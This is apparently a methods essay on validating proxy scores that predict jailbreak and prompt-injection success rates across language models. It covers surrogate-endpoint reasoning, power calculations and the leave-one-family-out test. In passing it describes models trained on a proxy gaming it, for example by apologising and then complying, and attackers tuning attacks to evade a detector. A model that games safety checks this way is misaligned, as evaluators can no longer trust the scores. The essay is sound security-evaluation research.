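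Reversing the score would not work everywhere. When Luo and colleagues compared scores from three models with outcomes from the same three, six of the nine AUROC intervals lay below 0.5 and none lay above it. But the score from Llama had an AUROC of 0.491 for outcomes from Mistral, which is no better than guessing. Adding tests with other attacks and judges brought the total to 23 results. Luo and colleagues calculate that these are equivalent to about 2.5 independent results, because they reuse the same requests. The labels are also uncertain, since the automated judges often disagreed.

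### Why these scores can't rank models

A proxy that separates successful from failed attempts against one model may be useless for comparing models. In the study by Luo and colleagues, each prompt's score comes from Llama and is the same whichever model receives the prompt. Every model therefore has the same average score on the 100 wrapped requests, but the attack success rates were 27% for Llama, 70% for Mistral and 10% for Qwen.

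Calculating the score separately inside each model doesn't solve the problem, because each model needs its own classifier, and a score of 60% from one classifier need not mean the same as 60% from another. Ye and colleagues labelled ordinary user text as tool output in four models, including gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. All four still represented it mostly as user text, with average scores between 76% and 88%. In a separate test with standard prompt injections, gpt-oss-20b had an ASR of 26%, while the other models tested had ASRs between 0% and 2%. The two tests used different texts, so this isn't a proper comparison, but it suggests that similar scores don't guarantee similar ASRs.

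To use such a score across models, researchers would have to calculate it with the same procedure for every model and compare the results with ASR. They would then again have only one data point per model.

### How medicine tests surrogate endpoints

None of these correlations shows that improving the proxy would make a model harder to attack. Medical researchers face the same question when they test a drug using a surrogate endpoint. This is a quicker measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival, which can take years to measure.

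In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Several drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs reduced deaths. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats, the surrogate for risk of death, had already decreased on one of the drugs. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

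Irregular beats did correlate with death, but damage to the heart can cause both. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the damage, and they could also trigger fatal rhythms.

In 1989, the year the first CAST results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for a valid surrogate. They translate directly to an intervention on a model, such as a new round of safety training:

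1. The intervention changes the proxy.
2. The intervention changes ASR.
3. The proxy is associated with attack success.
4. Once the proxy score is known, whether the model received the intervention gives no further information about attack success.

The fourth criterion is the demanding one. In symbols, if T is success, S is the proxy and Z is the intervention, it requires

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

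This condition fails if the intervention also affects the outcome in ways the proxy doesn't measure, as the drugs in CAST did. Ye and colleagues could test it on their 626 attempts by treating the rewording as the intervention. Among attempts with the same proxy score, original and reworded texts should succeed equally often. If the originals still succeeded more often, the wording would also be affecting success through something the proxy doesn't measure.

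Prentice's fourth criterion is hard to confirm because it requires evidence that a difference is absent, and a non-significant result from a small study doesn't provide that evidence. A third variable that affects both the proxy and success can also make the criterion fail or appear to hold. Meeting the criterion for one intervention is weak evidence that the proxy will meet it for another, which may work differently.

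Later statisticians, including Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs, therefore combined many trials and measured two associations. The individual-level association describes whether patients with better surrogate results also have better outcomes. The trial-level association describes whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Only the trial-level association helps predict how a new treatment will affect the outcome. A surrogate can have a strong individual-level association and almost no trial-level association if most treatments change it without affecting the underlying disease.

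The studies by Ye and Luo measure individual-level associations, where each individual is an attack attempt rather than a patient. A cross-model correlation is like comparing average blood pressure and death rates between hospitals, whose patients, staff and equipment all differ. Trial-level evidence requires many interventions on models, and few security studies collect it.

### Measuring changes instead of differences

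A team can build such a study from a handful of base models by applying many interventions to each one and measuring the proxy and ASR before and after. The interventions might include safety training with different data, training against known attacks, new system prompts, and removing some existing safety training. Because a model's size, family and original training data stay fixed, they can't explain why one intervention lowers ASR more than another.

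The team then plots one point per intervention, with the change in the proxy on one axis and the change in ASR on the other, and fits

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = a + b \times \Delta\text{proxy} + \text{error}.$$

The slope b gives the expected change in ASR for each point of change in the proxy. The intercept a should be close to zero, because an intervention that leaves a good proxy unchanged should also leave ASR unchanged. If a is well below zero, the interventions make the model safer in ways the proxy doesn't detect.

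Suppose the proxy is the percentage of plain harmful requests a model refuses, so higher is safer, and a team tries six interventions. The figures are invented.

| Intervention | Change in proxy | Change in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A little more safety training | +10 | −8 |
| Much more safety training | +20 | −18 |
| Training against known attacks | +8 | −25 |
| New system prompt | +15 | −12 |
| Removing safety training | −40 | +35 |
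| Training on the proxy's own requests | +30 | −1 |

The apparent support for the proxy, a correlation of −0.79, depends on the intervention that removed safety training. Among the five attempted improvements alone, the correlation is +0.65, so the interventions with larger gains on the proxy tended to reduce ASR less. Breaking a model's safety training damages many things at once, and almost any safety score will detect it. A developer choosing between improvements needs a proxy that tracks ASR among them.

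The variety of interventions matters more than the number of versions. Ten versions trained the same way at different strengths give ten points, but all of them share that training's side effects. A team can check whether the relation extends to new methods by leaving out one type of intervention at a time, fitting the line to the others and predicting the changes for the type left out. It should also fit a separate line for each base model, since the same training may affect each one differently.

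Changes are noisier than single scores. If a model's ASR is about 40% and the team uses a fresh sample of 50 requests each time, the change has a standard error of about 10 points. Using the same requests before and after usually reduces this noise, because some requests are harder than others for every version. The proxy and ASR still need separate requests and judges, because shared errors could make their changes correlate.

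Several existing datasets contain half of what such a study needs. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested five defences on five models, using tasks that were especially easy to attack. Without a defence, average ASR was 58.2%. Telling the agent throughout the run to ignore instructions in its materials lowered it to 14.3%, and marking which text came from outside sources lowered it by 32.5 points. Paraphrasing that text lowered ASR by 16.3 points on average but raised it for two of the five models.

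They did not report how these defences changed the length of runs without an attack. Measuring that would show whether defences that shorten runs also reduce ASR. Some of the defences and models were tested on different tasks, so a new study would have to compare them all on the same combinations of task and attack.

In another result from the same paper, training changed ASR much more than the choice of model did. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters had ASRs of 25.8% and 29.6%, respectively. Versions of these models trained against prompt injection had ASRs of 11.5% and 7.8%, so the larger model went from having the higher ASR to having the lower one. A proxy that reflected only the original difference between the models would have missed both the drop in ASR and the reversal.

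The experiment by Helm and colleagues with 100 system prompts on one Gemma model comes closer to a complete design because it recorded both ASR and responses to a few test prompts under each system prompt. However, it varied only the system prompt, so it can't show whether their method would also detect the effect of new training.

### Training on the proxy

Even a proxy that predicted the effects of past interventions can fail once developers train directly on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people make it a target. It happens because a proxy score depends partly on vulnerability and partly on other factors, and training will change whichever is easiest to change.

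Choosing between existing versions of a model carries less risk. Suppose a developer has ten versions whose proxy scores and vulnerability follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.7, with better proxy scores going with lower vulnerability. Picking the version with the best proxy score would achieve, on average, 70% of the improvement from picking the least vulnerable version. The relation between the two scores still holds because choosing a version doesn't change any of them.

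The correlation between a proxy score and attack success may not hold for new versions of a model produced by further training. If the proxy counts refusals of 100 plain requests, a developer can train the model to recognise those requests. The score may then rise to 100% while attacks with other wordings succeed as often as before, as in the last row of the table above. If the proxy looks for refusal phrases, the model may learn to begin with an apology and then comply. In both cases, the original correlation came from models whose developers had not been training for that score.

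Luo and colleagues report a related effect in their own measuring tool. They inserted a short sequence of trainable numbers into the prompt and adjusted it to widen the difference in attention between harmless and harmful prompts. On Llama, this made the attention response about 22 times as large as that of an untrained sequence of the same size, but a simple classifier using the response separated the two kinds of prompt slightly less well (AUROC 0.931 instead of 0.944). In further experiments, widening the difference on familiar data could reduce the score's accuracy on new data to near chance. Although they were training the tool rather than the model under test, the attention difference grew without making the tool better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

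Attackers can also exploit a proxy that a company uses to filter prompts, by searching for attacks that both succeed and score well on it. Qin and colleagues designed computer-optimised attacks in this way to evade their own detector, and it caught fewer of them.

A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the proxy out of training and using it only to check the result. Repeatedly discarding models that fail the check and retraining still optimizes for the proxy to some extent, so the requests used to compute it should change each round. If the developer trains on the proxy, it has to run the full attacks on the trained model to find out whether ASR fell by as much as the proxy predicted. That removes the saving in computing time that made the proxy attractive.

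## How many models and which tests would support the claim

A developer that keeps a proxy out of training can still use it as usual, to estimate the attack success rate (ASR) of a model nobody has attacked yet. The number of models a validation study needs depends on the claim. About 14 unrelated models are enough to show that a strong proxy has some relation to ASR. Showing that the proxy correlates with ASR better than general capability does can take more than 50.

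### Calculating the number of models

The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant result when the relation it is looking for exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The calculation uses Fisher's scale, on which artanh(r) has a standard error of 1/√(k−3) with k models. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to get that far, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in total. Solving for k gives

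$$k = 3 + \left(\frac{2.80}{\mathrm{artanh}(R)}\right)^2,$$

where R is the true correlation. If R is 0.5, artanh(R) is 0.549 and k is 3 + 26 = 29. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required*, from a psychology research unit in Cambridge, cites a quicker rule, 8/R². It gives 32 models for the same case, so the two roughly agree.

The table lists how many independent models are needed to support each of several claims. The numbers are for 80% power and a two-sided 5% level, except for the interval estimate, where power does not apply.

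| Claim | Assumed true correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| The correlation is not zero | 0.3 | 85 |
| The correlation is not zero | 0.5 | 29 |
| The correlation is not zero | 0.7 | 14 |
| The correlation exceeds 0.7 | 0.9 | 25 |
| The correlation is known to within about 0.1 | 0.8 | 53 |
| The proxy correlates with ASR better than capability does | 0.9, against 0.8 for capability | 53 |

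The estimate to within 0.1 needs a different formula, because the aim is a narrow confidence interval rather than a significant test. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, found that a two-stage approximation works well. The first stage uses the large-sample standard deviation of r. For an interval of total width w,

$$k = 3 + 4\,(1-R^2)^2\left(\frac{1.96}{w}\right)^2.$$

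For an expected correlation of R = 0.8 and a target interval width of w = 0.2, the first stage gives k = 53 models. The second stage calculates the Fisher interval for 53 models, which runs from 0.68 to 0.88. Its width is 0.204, slightly over the target, and 56 models bring it just under 0.2. The interval extends further below the estimate than above it, so a team that wants the lower end to be no more than 0.1 below the estimate needs 75 models.

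All these numbers depend on a guess about the true correlation. The *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian veterinary institute, advises researchers to report the assumed correlation and the null value along with the sample size. A team with no basis for a guess can keep adding models until the confidence interval is narrow enough, an approach developed in *Sequential Accuracy in Parameter Estimation for Population Correlation Coefficients*. The stopping rule has to depend on the interval's width, because stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 produces too many false positives.

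### Why zero is the wrong value to test against

Most proxy papers test whether the correlation differs from zero, which hardly anyone doubts. Newer models differ from older ones in so many ways that two scores with little in common will often correlate slightly, and that correlation will be significant in a large enough study. With 85 models, a true correlation of 0.3 will usually be significant, but predicting ASR from a proxy with that correlation reduces the error by only 5% compared with guessing the average ASR for every model. Deutsch and colleagues make the same complaint about metrics for machine-written summaries, where some papers report only that a correlation differs from zero.

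A better test asks whether the correlation exceeds a minimum useful value, R₀, chosen in advance. The formula stays the same except that the distance is now measured from R₀:

$$k = 3 + \left(\frac{2.80}{\mathrm{artanh}(R)-\mathrm{artanh}(R_0)}\right)^2.$$

For a true correlation of 0.9 and a minimum R₀ of 0.7, the distance is 1.472 − 0.867 = 0.605, which gives 25 models. The number needed depends heavily on how far the true correlation exceeds the minimum. If the true correlation is 0.95, 12 models are enough, but if it is 0.8, the study needs 150. The results support the claim if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above R₀. This requires an observed r of at least 0.86 with 25 models, or 0.92 with ten.

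The minimum acceptable correlation, R₀, should depend on the decision the proxy will inform. Suppose ASR has a standard deviation of 25 points across the models a company might use, and the company can tolerate a typical prediction error of 10 points. Then √(1−R₀²) must be 10/25, so R₀ is about 0.92. Showing that a proxy exceeds this minimum requires 34 models if its true correlation is 0.97.

Testing a limit on the prediction error is often simpler than testing a correlation. For example, a team might claim that its formula predicts ASR to within 10 percentage points for at least 80% of new models. It fixes the formula, then tests it on models that were not used in the fitting. If only 80% of models really fell within the limit, the chance that 14 independent models would all do so is about 4% (0.8¹⁴ = 0.044), so 14 successes out of 14 support the claim. If the team allows one miss, it needs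 22 models to keep this chance below 5%. The test doesn't require a linear relationship or normally distributed errors, and a buyer can understand the result.

### Comparing the proxy with capability

Capability scores are public for most models, so a proxy has to predict attack success better than they do. Teams often test each correlation separately, find that only the proxy's is significant, and conclude that the proxy is better. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* calls this "malpractice". Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, call it a fallacy, and their free software runs the proper tests.

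In a hypothetical study of eight models, a proxy correlates with ASR at 0.80 (p = 0.02) and capability correlates with ASR at 0.60 (p = 0.12). If the proxy and capability correlate with each other at 0.60, the p-value for the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 is 0.42, so the study provides no real evidence that either is a better predictor of ASR.

That p-value comes from a test by Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin. It allows for the fact that both correlations use the same models and the same ASRs. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the proxy and capability with ASR, both signed so that they are positive, and let r₁₂ be the correlation between the proxy and capability. Then

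$$Z = \big(\mathrm{artanh}\,r_1-\mathrm{artanh}\,r_2\big)\sqrt{\frac{k-3}{2(1-r_{12})\,h}},\qquad h=\frac{1-f\,\bar{r}^2}{1-\bar{r}^2},\qquad f=\frac{1-r_{12}}{2(1-\bar{r}^2)},$$

where $\bar{r}^2$ is the average of r₁² and r₂², and f is set to 1 if it comes out higher. The difference is significant if Z is beyond ±1.96.

For r₁ = 0.9, r₂ = 0.8 and r₁₂ = 0.85, $\bar{r}^2$ is 0.725, f is 0.273 and h is 2.917, so 2(1−r₁₂)h is 0.875. The difference on Fisher's scale is 0.374. Setting Z to 2.80 gives k = 3 + 7.85 × 0.875/0.374², which rounds up to 53 models. With ten models, the same correlations give Z = 1.06 and a p-value of 0.29. If capability correlated with ASR at 0.85 instead of 0.80, the metric's advantage would be smaller and the study would need 166 models.

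The software offers nine such tests and a confidence interval for the difference. In an example with 291 people, Diedenhofen and Musch get p-values between 0.005 and 0.006 from all nine. The tests may not agree this closely in small samples, so a team should name its test in advance.

A proxy can be useful even if it doesn't predict attack success better than capability does, as long as it adds information that capability lacks. The partial correlation between the proxy and attack success, controlling for capability, measures this. In the example it is 0.70, which takes about 15 models to detect, while showing that the proxy is the better single predictor takes 53. The claim that the proxy adds information is also usually more useful, since people can use both scores together. But testing it requires a reliable measure of capability.

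### Adjusting for related models

These figures are all numbers of independent models. NIVEDI lists independence as an assumption of rank correlations, and Pearson's r also requires it. If the models come in families of m, a rough adjustment is to multiply the figures by 1 + (m−1) × ICCx × ICCy, the denominator of the formula for the effective number of models.

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires 29 models if each comes from a different family. If both ICCs are 0.8 and the team tests two models per family, the multiplier is 1.64, so the team needs 48 models from 24 families. With four per family, the multiplier is 2.92, and the team needs 88 models from 22 families. Testing one model per family therefore requires the fewest attacks.

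*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) illustrates how little related models may add to a correlation. It compares twelve models trained with one data recipe, whose average vulnerability to adversarial harmful prompts ranged only from 0.463 to 0.512. As the title indicates, the models failed on different prompts, but a cross-model correlation uses only the averages. With twelve averages this close together, a team could learn almost nothing about whether a proxy tracks ASR.

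### The leave-one-family-out test

The most convincing evidence for a proxy is that it accurately predicts attack success for a developer whose models the team left out when fitting the relation.

1. Group the models into families by developer, base model and training data, before looking at any ASR.
2. Leave out one family and fit a line predicting ASR from the proxy on all the others. Any tuning, such as choosing between versions of the proxy, has to happen here too.
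3. Predict the ASR of each model in the family left out. Replace predictions below 0% or above 100% with those limits.
4. Record the absolute errors in percentage points and average them within the family, so that a developer with ten models doesn't dominate.
5. Repeat for every family and average the results.
6. Do the same with two baselines, the mean ASR of the fitted models and a line that uses capability alone. A line that uses capability and the proxy together shows whether the proxy adds anything.

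Published data are enough to try it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports the ASRs of seven models for plain requests and for four kinds of attack, with 50 prompts each. Treat the ASR on plain requests as the proxy, and the average over the four attacks as the target. (The paper doesn't propose this proxy.)

| Model | Plain requests | Average of four attacks |
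|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 35.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 32.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 21.5% |

The correlation is 0.94 (p ≈ 0.001, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.99), which is excellent by the standards of this literature. The next table gives the leave-one-family-out errors in ASR points. Parameter count substitutes for capability scores, which the paper's table doesn't include.

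| Family left out | Line on the proxy | Mean ASR | Line on parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.0 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| Llama (3 models) | 6.6 | 12.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen | 5.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemma | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Phi | 3.5 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| Average | 10.9 | 12.8 | 12.3 |

Although the correlation is 0.94, the proxy's predictions are on average less than two points better than guessing the mean, and for two of the five families they are worse. Mistral-7B is responsible for much of that correlation, because it fails far more often than the rest on both measures. Without it, the slope depends on two models that each complied with two plain requests out of 50. The line fitted without Mistral predicts an ASR of 152% for it, an error of 86 points before the cap. With only five families, the averages are very uncertain, so the proxy might be better or worse than it looks here.

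Helm and colleagues split their 82 models at random. The models came from only 24 providers, so a test model often had related models from the same provider among the fitted ones. Their error is therefore the right estimate for a new model from a provider already in the data. Leaving out whole providers would show how well the method works on models from a new provider, and their data would allow it.

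A team can test whether the proxy's advantage could be due to chance by computing the difference in error for each family and randomly flipping the signs of those differences. With five families there are 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06. With six families it is 0.03.

The same idea works for attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left one family of attacks at a time out of a detector's training, then tested the detector on that family. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks in each of four families. A validation study could fit its line using all attacks but one, then check whether the proxy ranks models correctly on the attack left out.

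### Guidance from research on text-generation metrics

Researchers who study automatic scores for translations and summaries have argued about these designs for years. Wei recommends a minimum of five systems, but that is a poor basis for choosing a sample size because, by the formula above, a study of five has 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.96 or higher. With ten systems, the true correlation must still be about 0.79 or higher.

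Wei's advice on choosing systems holds up better. He recommends mixing baselines with the best current systems and including several technical approaches, plus variations such as one system trained on less data. His example is the translation metric BLEU, which scores rule-based translators lower than human raters do. Its correlations with human ratings rose when evaluations stopped including those translators. A security study that leaves out reasoning models or heavily defended models could likewise make its proxy look more accurate than it is.

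He also recommends Williams' test for comparing two metrics. Deutsch and colleagues attributed the test's low power on their summaries to low correlations. In one translation dataset, where metrics correlated with human ratings at about 0.9 on average, the test found significant differences between 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When they shifted the average correlation down to 0.6, it found only three. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin's test behaves similarly. If the two predictors again correlate at 0.85, distinguishing a correlation of 0.9 from one of 0.8 takes 53 models, while distinguishing 0.6 from 0.5 takes 162.

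They prefer a permutation test, which puts both metrics on the same scale, randomly swaps their scores for individual summaries, and checks how often the resulting difference in correlation is at least as large as the observed one. Capability scores and proxies usually come from different questions, so a security team would have to swap a model's two overall scores instead, or swap the scores for a whole model family at once.

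For confidence intervals, they recommend resampling both systems and inputs. The Fisher interval did somewhat worse. It contained the correlation from held-out systems and documents 72%, 87% and 85% of the time in their three datasets, where about 83% would be reasonable. It is still usable, and may be the only practical choice with fewer than ten models, because resampling fails with so few.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends estimating power by simulation. Researchers assume an effect, simulate many datasets that contain it, run the planned test on each, and count how often the result is significant. In the paper's example, 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. The paper suggests trying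 a range of plausible effects. It also warns against calculating power afterwards from the observed effect, because an effect overestimated by chance will make the study look more powerful than it was.

Testing more prompts makes each model's ASR more precise, but it can't make up for a lack of models. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar benefit from larger samples, using pairs of summarisation systems one or two points apart on an automatic score. Human ratings of 100 summaries had about a 20% chance of telling such a pair apart, and ratings of 500 had about a 50% chance.

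### A study with 27 models

Image-recognition researchers have recently run larger proxy studies than security researchers usually attempt. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) presents a score meant to predict how well image classifiers will do on unfamiliar kinds of images without testing them on those images. The score compares how much a classifier's output changes between two images of the same thing with how much it changes between two unrelated images. Across 27 classifiers, it had a rank correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of images of objects seen from odd angles, and at least 0.90 with accuracy on four other image sets.

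With 27 models, the study has a simulated power of 97% to detect a true correlation of 0.7 and 68% to detect one of 0.5. Dropping any single model changes the correlations by at most 0.026. Partial correlations controlling for ordinary accuracy range from 0.66 to 0.95.

The power calculation assumes that the 27 models are independent, but they include several ResNets, several vision transformers and so on, all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If the models formed ten equal families with an intraclass correlation of 0.8, they would count as about 13 independent models, and the power to detect a correlation of 0.7 would be roughly 75%. Dropping one model at a time doesn't address this, because other models from the same family remain.

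Mahbub and Biswas also ran a better check, keeping only one model per architecture. The correlation across the remaining ten models was still 0.99 (95% interval, 0.92 to just under 1), so variation within architectures didn't create the result. All ten were trained on ImageNet, so the evidence covers little beyond ImageNet classifiers.

Some of the paper's statistical claims go too far. It states that high power rules out "under-powered false positives", but when there is no relation, a 5% test gives false positives 5% of the time at any sample size. It also reports power above 99.8% for the correlations it observed, which is the after-the-fact calculation that Card and colleagues warn against. In a second set of 44 chest X-ray models, the score did no better than ordinary labelled accuracy at predicting performance in other hospitals (0.75 against 0.80 in one of them). An appendix calls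 the two statistically equivalent because the difference wasn't significant, but showing equivalence would take a confidence interval that excludes any difference large enough to matter. The score does seem to add some information, though, since its partial correlation, controlling for labelled accuracy, was 0.55.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests whether pairs of language models with differently organised outputs make fewer of the same mistakes. Its 38 models form 703 pairs, but these are not independent observations because each model appears in 37 of them. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled models, so that all the pairs containing a model entered or left the sample together. Studies that pair attackers with targets likewise need to resample attackers and targets rather than individual pairs.

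Their headline result is a partial correlation of −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. They computed that interval by treating the ten benchmarks as independent, although all ten use the same 38 models. When they resampled models within each benchmark, the interval excluded zero on only four of the ten. All ten estimates were negative, which is encouraging, but the headline interval is probably too narrow for a claim about other models.

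### A study plan

Suppose a team wants to show that its proxy has a correlation above 0.7 with attack success rate (ASR) and predicts ASR for models from unfamiliar developers better than capability does.

The team chooses two models from each of 24 families, for a total of 48. That is about as many families as anyone can easily reach, since Helm and colleagues found 24 providers on one commercial service. Some families will share base models, and the team should merge those families before it starts. The two models within each family should differ in size or age, and the full set should cover the range of models on which people will use the proxy. If the intraclass correlations (ICCs) within families are 0.8, the 48 models provide about as much information as 29 independent models. If the true correlation is 0.9, the study then has roughly 87% power to show that the correlation exceeds 0.7.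 Even if both models in every family were identical, the power would be 79%.

With the same 29 models, the team would have only a 53% chance of showing that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 beats capability with a correlation of 0.8. It should know this before spending the money. The team could make its main test whether the proxy adds predictive value beyond capability, which takes fewer models to show, and treat the direct comparison with capability as secondary.

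A hundred harmful requests, spread over twenty topics, give an attack success rate (ASR) near 40% a standard error of about 5 points. If ASR has a standard deviation of 25 points across models, its reliability is already 0.96. Four hundred requests would raise it to 0.99 and quadruple the cost. Measuring the proxy requires a separate set of 100 requests from the same topics.

The attacks need to have success rates that differ between models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports that obfuscated requests succeeded 56% to 72% of the time on all seven models, so they do little to show which models are weaker. Success rates for hypothetical framing ranged from 18% to 94%. The plan should include at least one attack that adapts to its target, and should give every model the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching attempts and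 reporting how failures accumulate as the number of attempts increases. When they sampled 100 responses to each unmodified request, a language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of requests, while keyword matching found at least one for every request.

The choice of judge can change how the models rank. In the seven-model study, Llama-3.1-8B had the second-lowest ASR under the main judge, at 18%, and the highest under a rule-based one, at 41%. The rank correlation between the two sets of ASRs was only 0.38, so no proxy could closely track both. The team therefore picks one definition of success, has people label about 100 responses per model to check the judge's error rates, and uses a different judge for the proxy.

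**Preregistration.** Before collecting any ASRs, the team publishes a dated document that fixes its analysis. It states

- which models belong to which family, and what would exclude a model
- the exact version of the proxy, the attacks, the judge and the capability score
- the main test (here, whether the interval for r lies wholly above 0.7, with families as the resampling unit)
- the largest prediction error the team would call useful, and the baselines
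- what it will conclude if the result falls short.

The rule for excluding models is easy to overlook. Panfilov and colleagues left out four unusually resistant models before fitting their curve, and explained why. Readers would more easily accept such a decision if a team made it before seeing the results. The team can still explore the data afterwards if it labels that work exploratory. It should develop the proxy on different models from those used to validate it.

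**Simulation.** The effective-number formula assumes no relation between proxy and ASR, so it gives only a first guess at power. To simulate the study properly, the team writes each model's proxy score as a family part plus its own part,

$$x_{fj} = \sqrt{\mathrm{ICC}_x}\;u_f + \sqrt{1-\mathrm{ICC}_x}\;v_{fj},$$

and does the same for vulnerability. It chooses one correlation for the family parts and another for the models' own parts. It then converts each vulnerability to a success probability, draws the outcomes of 100 requests, and runs the whole preregistered analysis on the result. The share of several thousand such runs that meet the criterion is the power. For the threshold test, the team also runs the simulation with a true correlation of exactly 0.7, where the criterion should succeed about 2.5% of the time. If it succeeds more often, the test is too lenient for this family structure.

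The overall correlation can be high even when the correlation within model families is weak. If the metric and attack success both have ICCs of 0.8, a correlation of 0.9 between families and 0.3 within them gives an overall correlation of 0.78. Such a metric would be good for choosing between developers but nearly useless for choosing among one developer's models.

To confirm the relation, the team then freezes its formula and predicts the attack success rates of the next 14 suitable models released, ideally from different families. This tests whether the relation holds for new models, which is what most users care about. Testing whether changes to a model move both scores together would require a separate experiment.

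### When only six models are available

Many teams can't do any of this. With six unrelated models, an observed correlation has to exceed 0.81 to differ significantly from zero and 0.96 to show that the true correlation is above 0.7. If the true correlation is 0.9, the study has about an 18% chance of showing that it is above 0.7. A team with six models should therefore make a narrower claim than one about models in general.

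A study with six models should take them from six different developers. One option is to choose three pairs, each with nearly equal capability scores but very different proxy scores, and predict which model in each pair is easier to attack. With a useless proxy metric, all three predictions would be right one time in eight. Three correct predictions therefore wouldn't be statistically significant, but capability couldn't easily explain them, and two more correctly predicted pairs would lower the one-sided probability to 1 in 32.

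Six models can also refute a strong claim. Suppose a team states in advance that its formula is within 10 points of the true ASR for 90% of models. If the claim were true, the formula would miss by more than 10 points on three or more of the six models less than 2% of the time. But if the formula is within 10 points on all six, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that it is that accurate for at least 61% of similar models.

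The most useful thing to publish from a small study is its table of scores, along with the requests, judge and settings. If four teams each test a different set of six models and report only correlations, a reader can average the correlations on Fisher's scale, which gives about the same precision as one study of 15 models. If the teams used the same protocol and share their scores, the reader can combine them into one study of 24 models. Combining the scores adds no models if all four teams tested the same six.

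An honest summary of such a study might read (with invented figures): "Across six models from six developers, the proxy and ASR correlated at 0.90 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.99). In a leave-one-out test, the mean error was 11 points, compared with 17 for guessing the average. We did not have enough models to compare the proxy with capability scores, or to tell whether it would work on other models." The title and abstract should keep to the same claim. Six models are too few to support terms such as "validated" or "predicts vulnerability".
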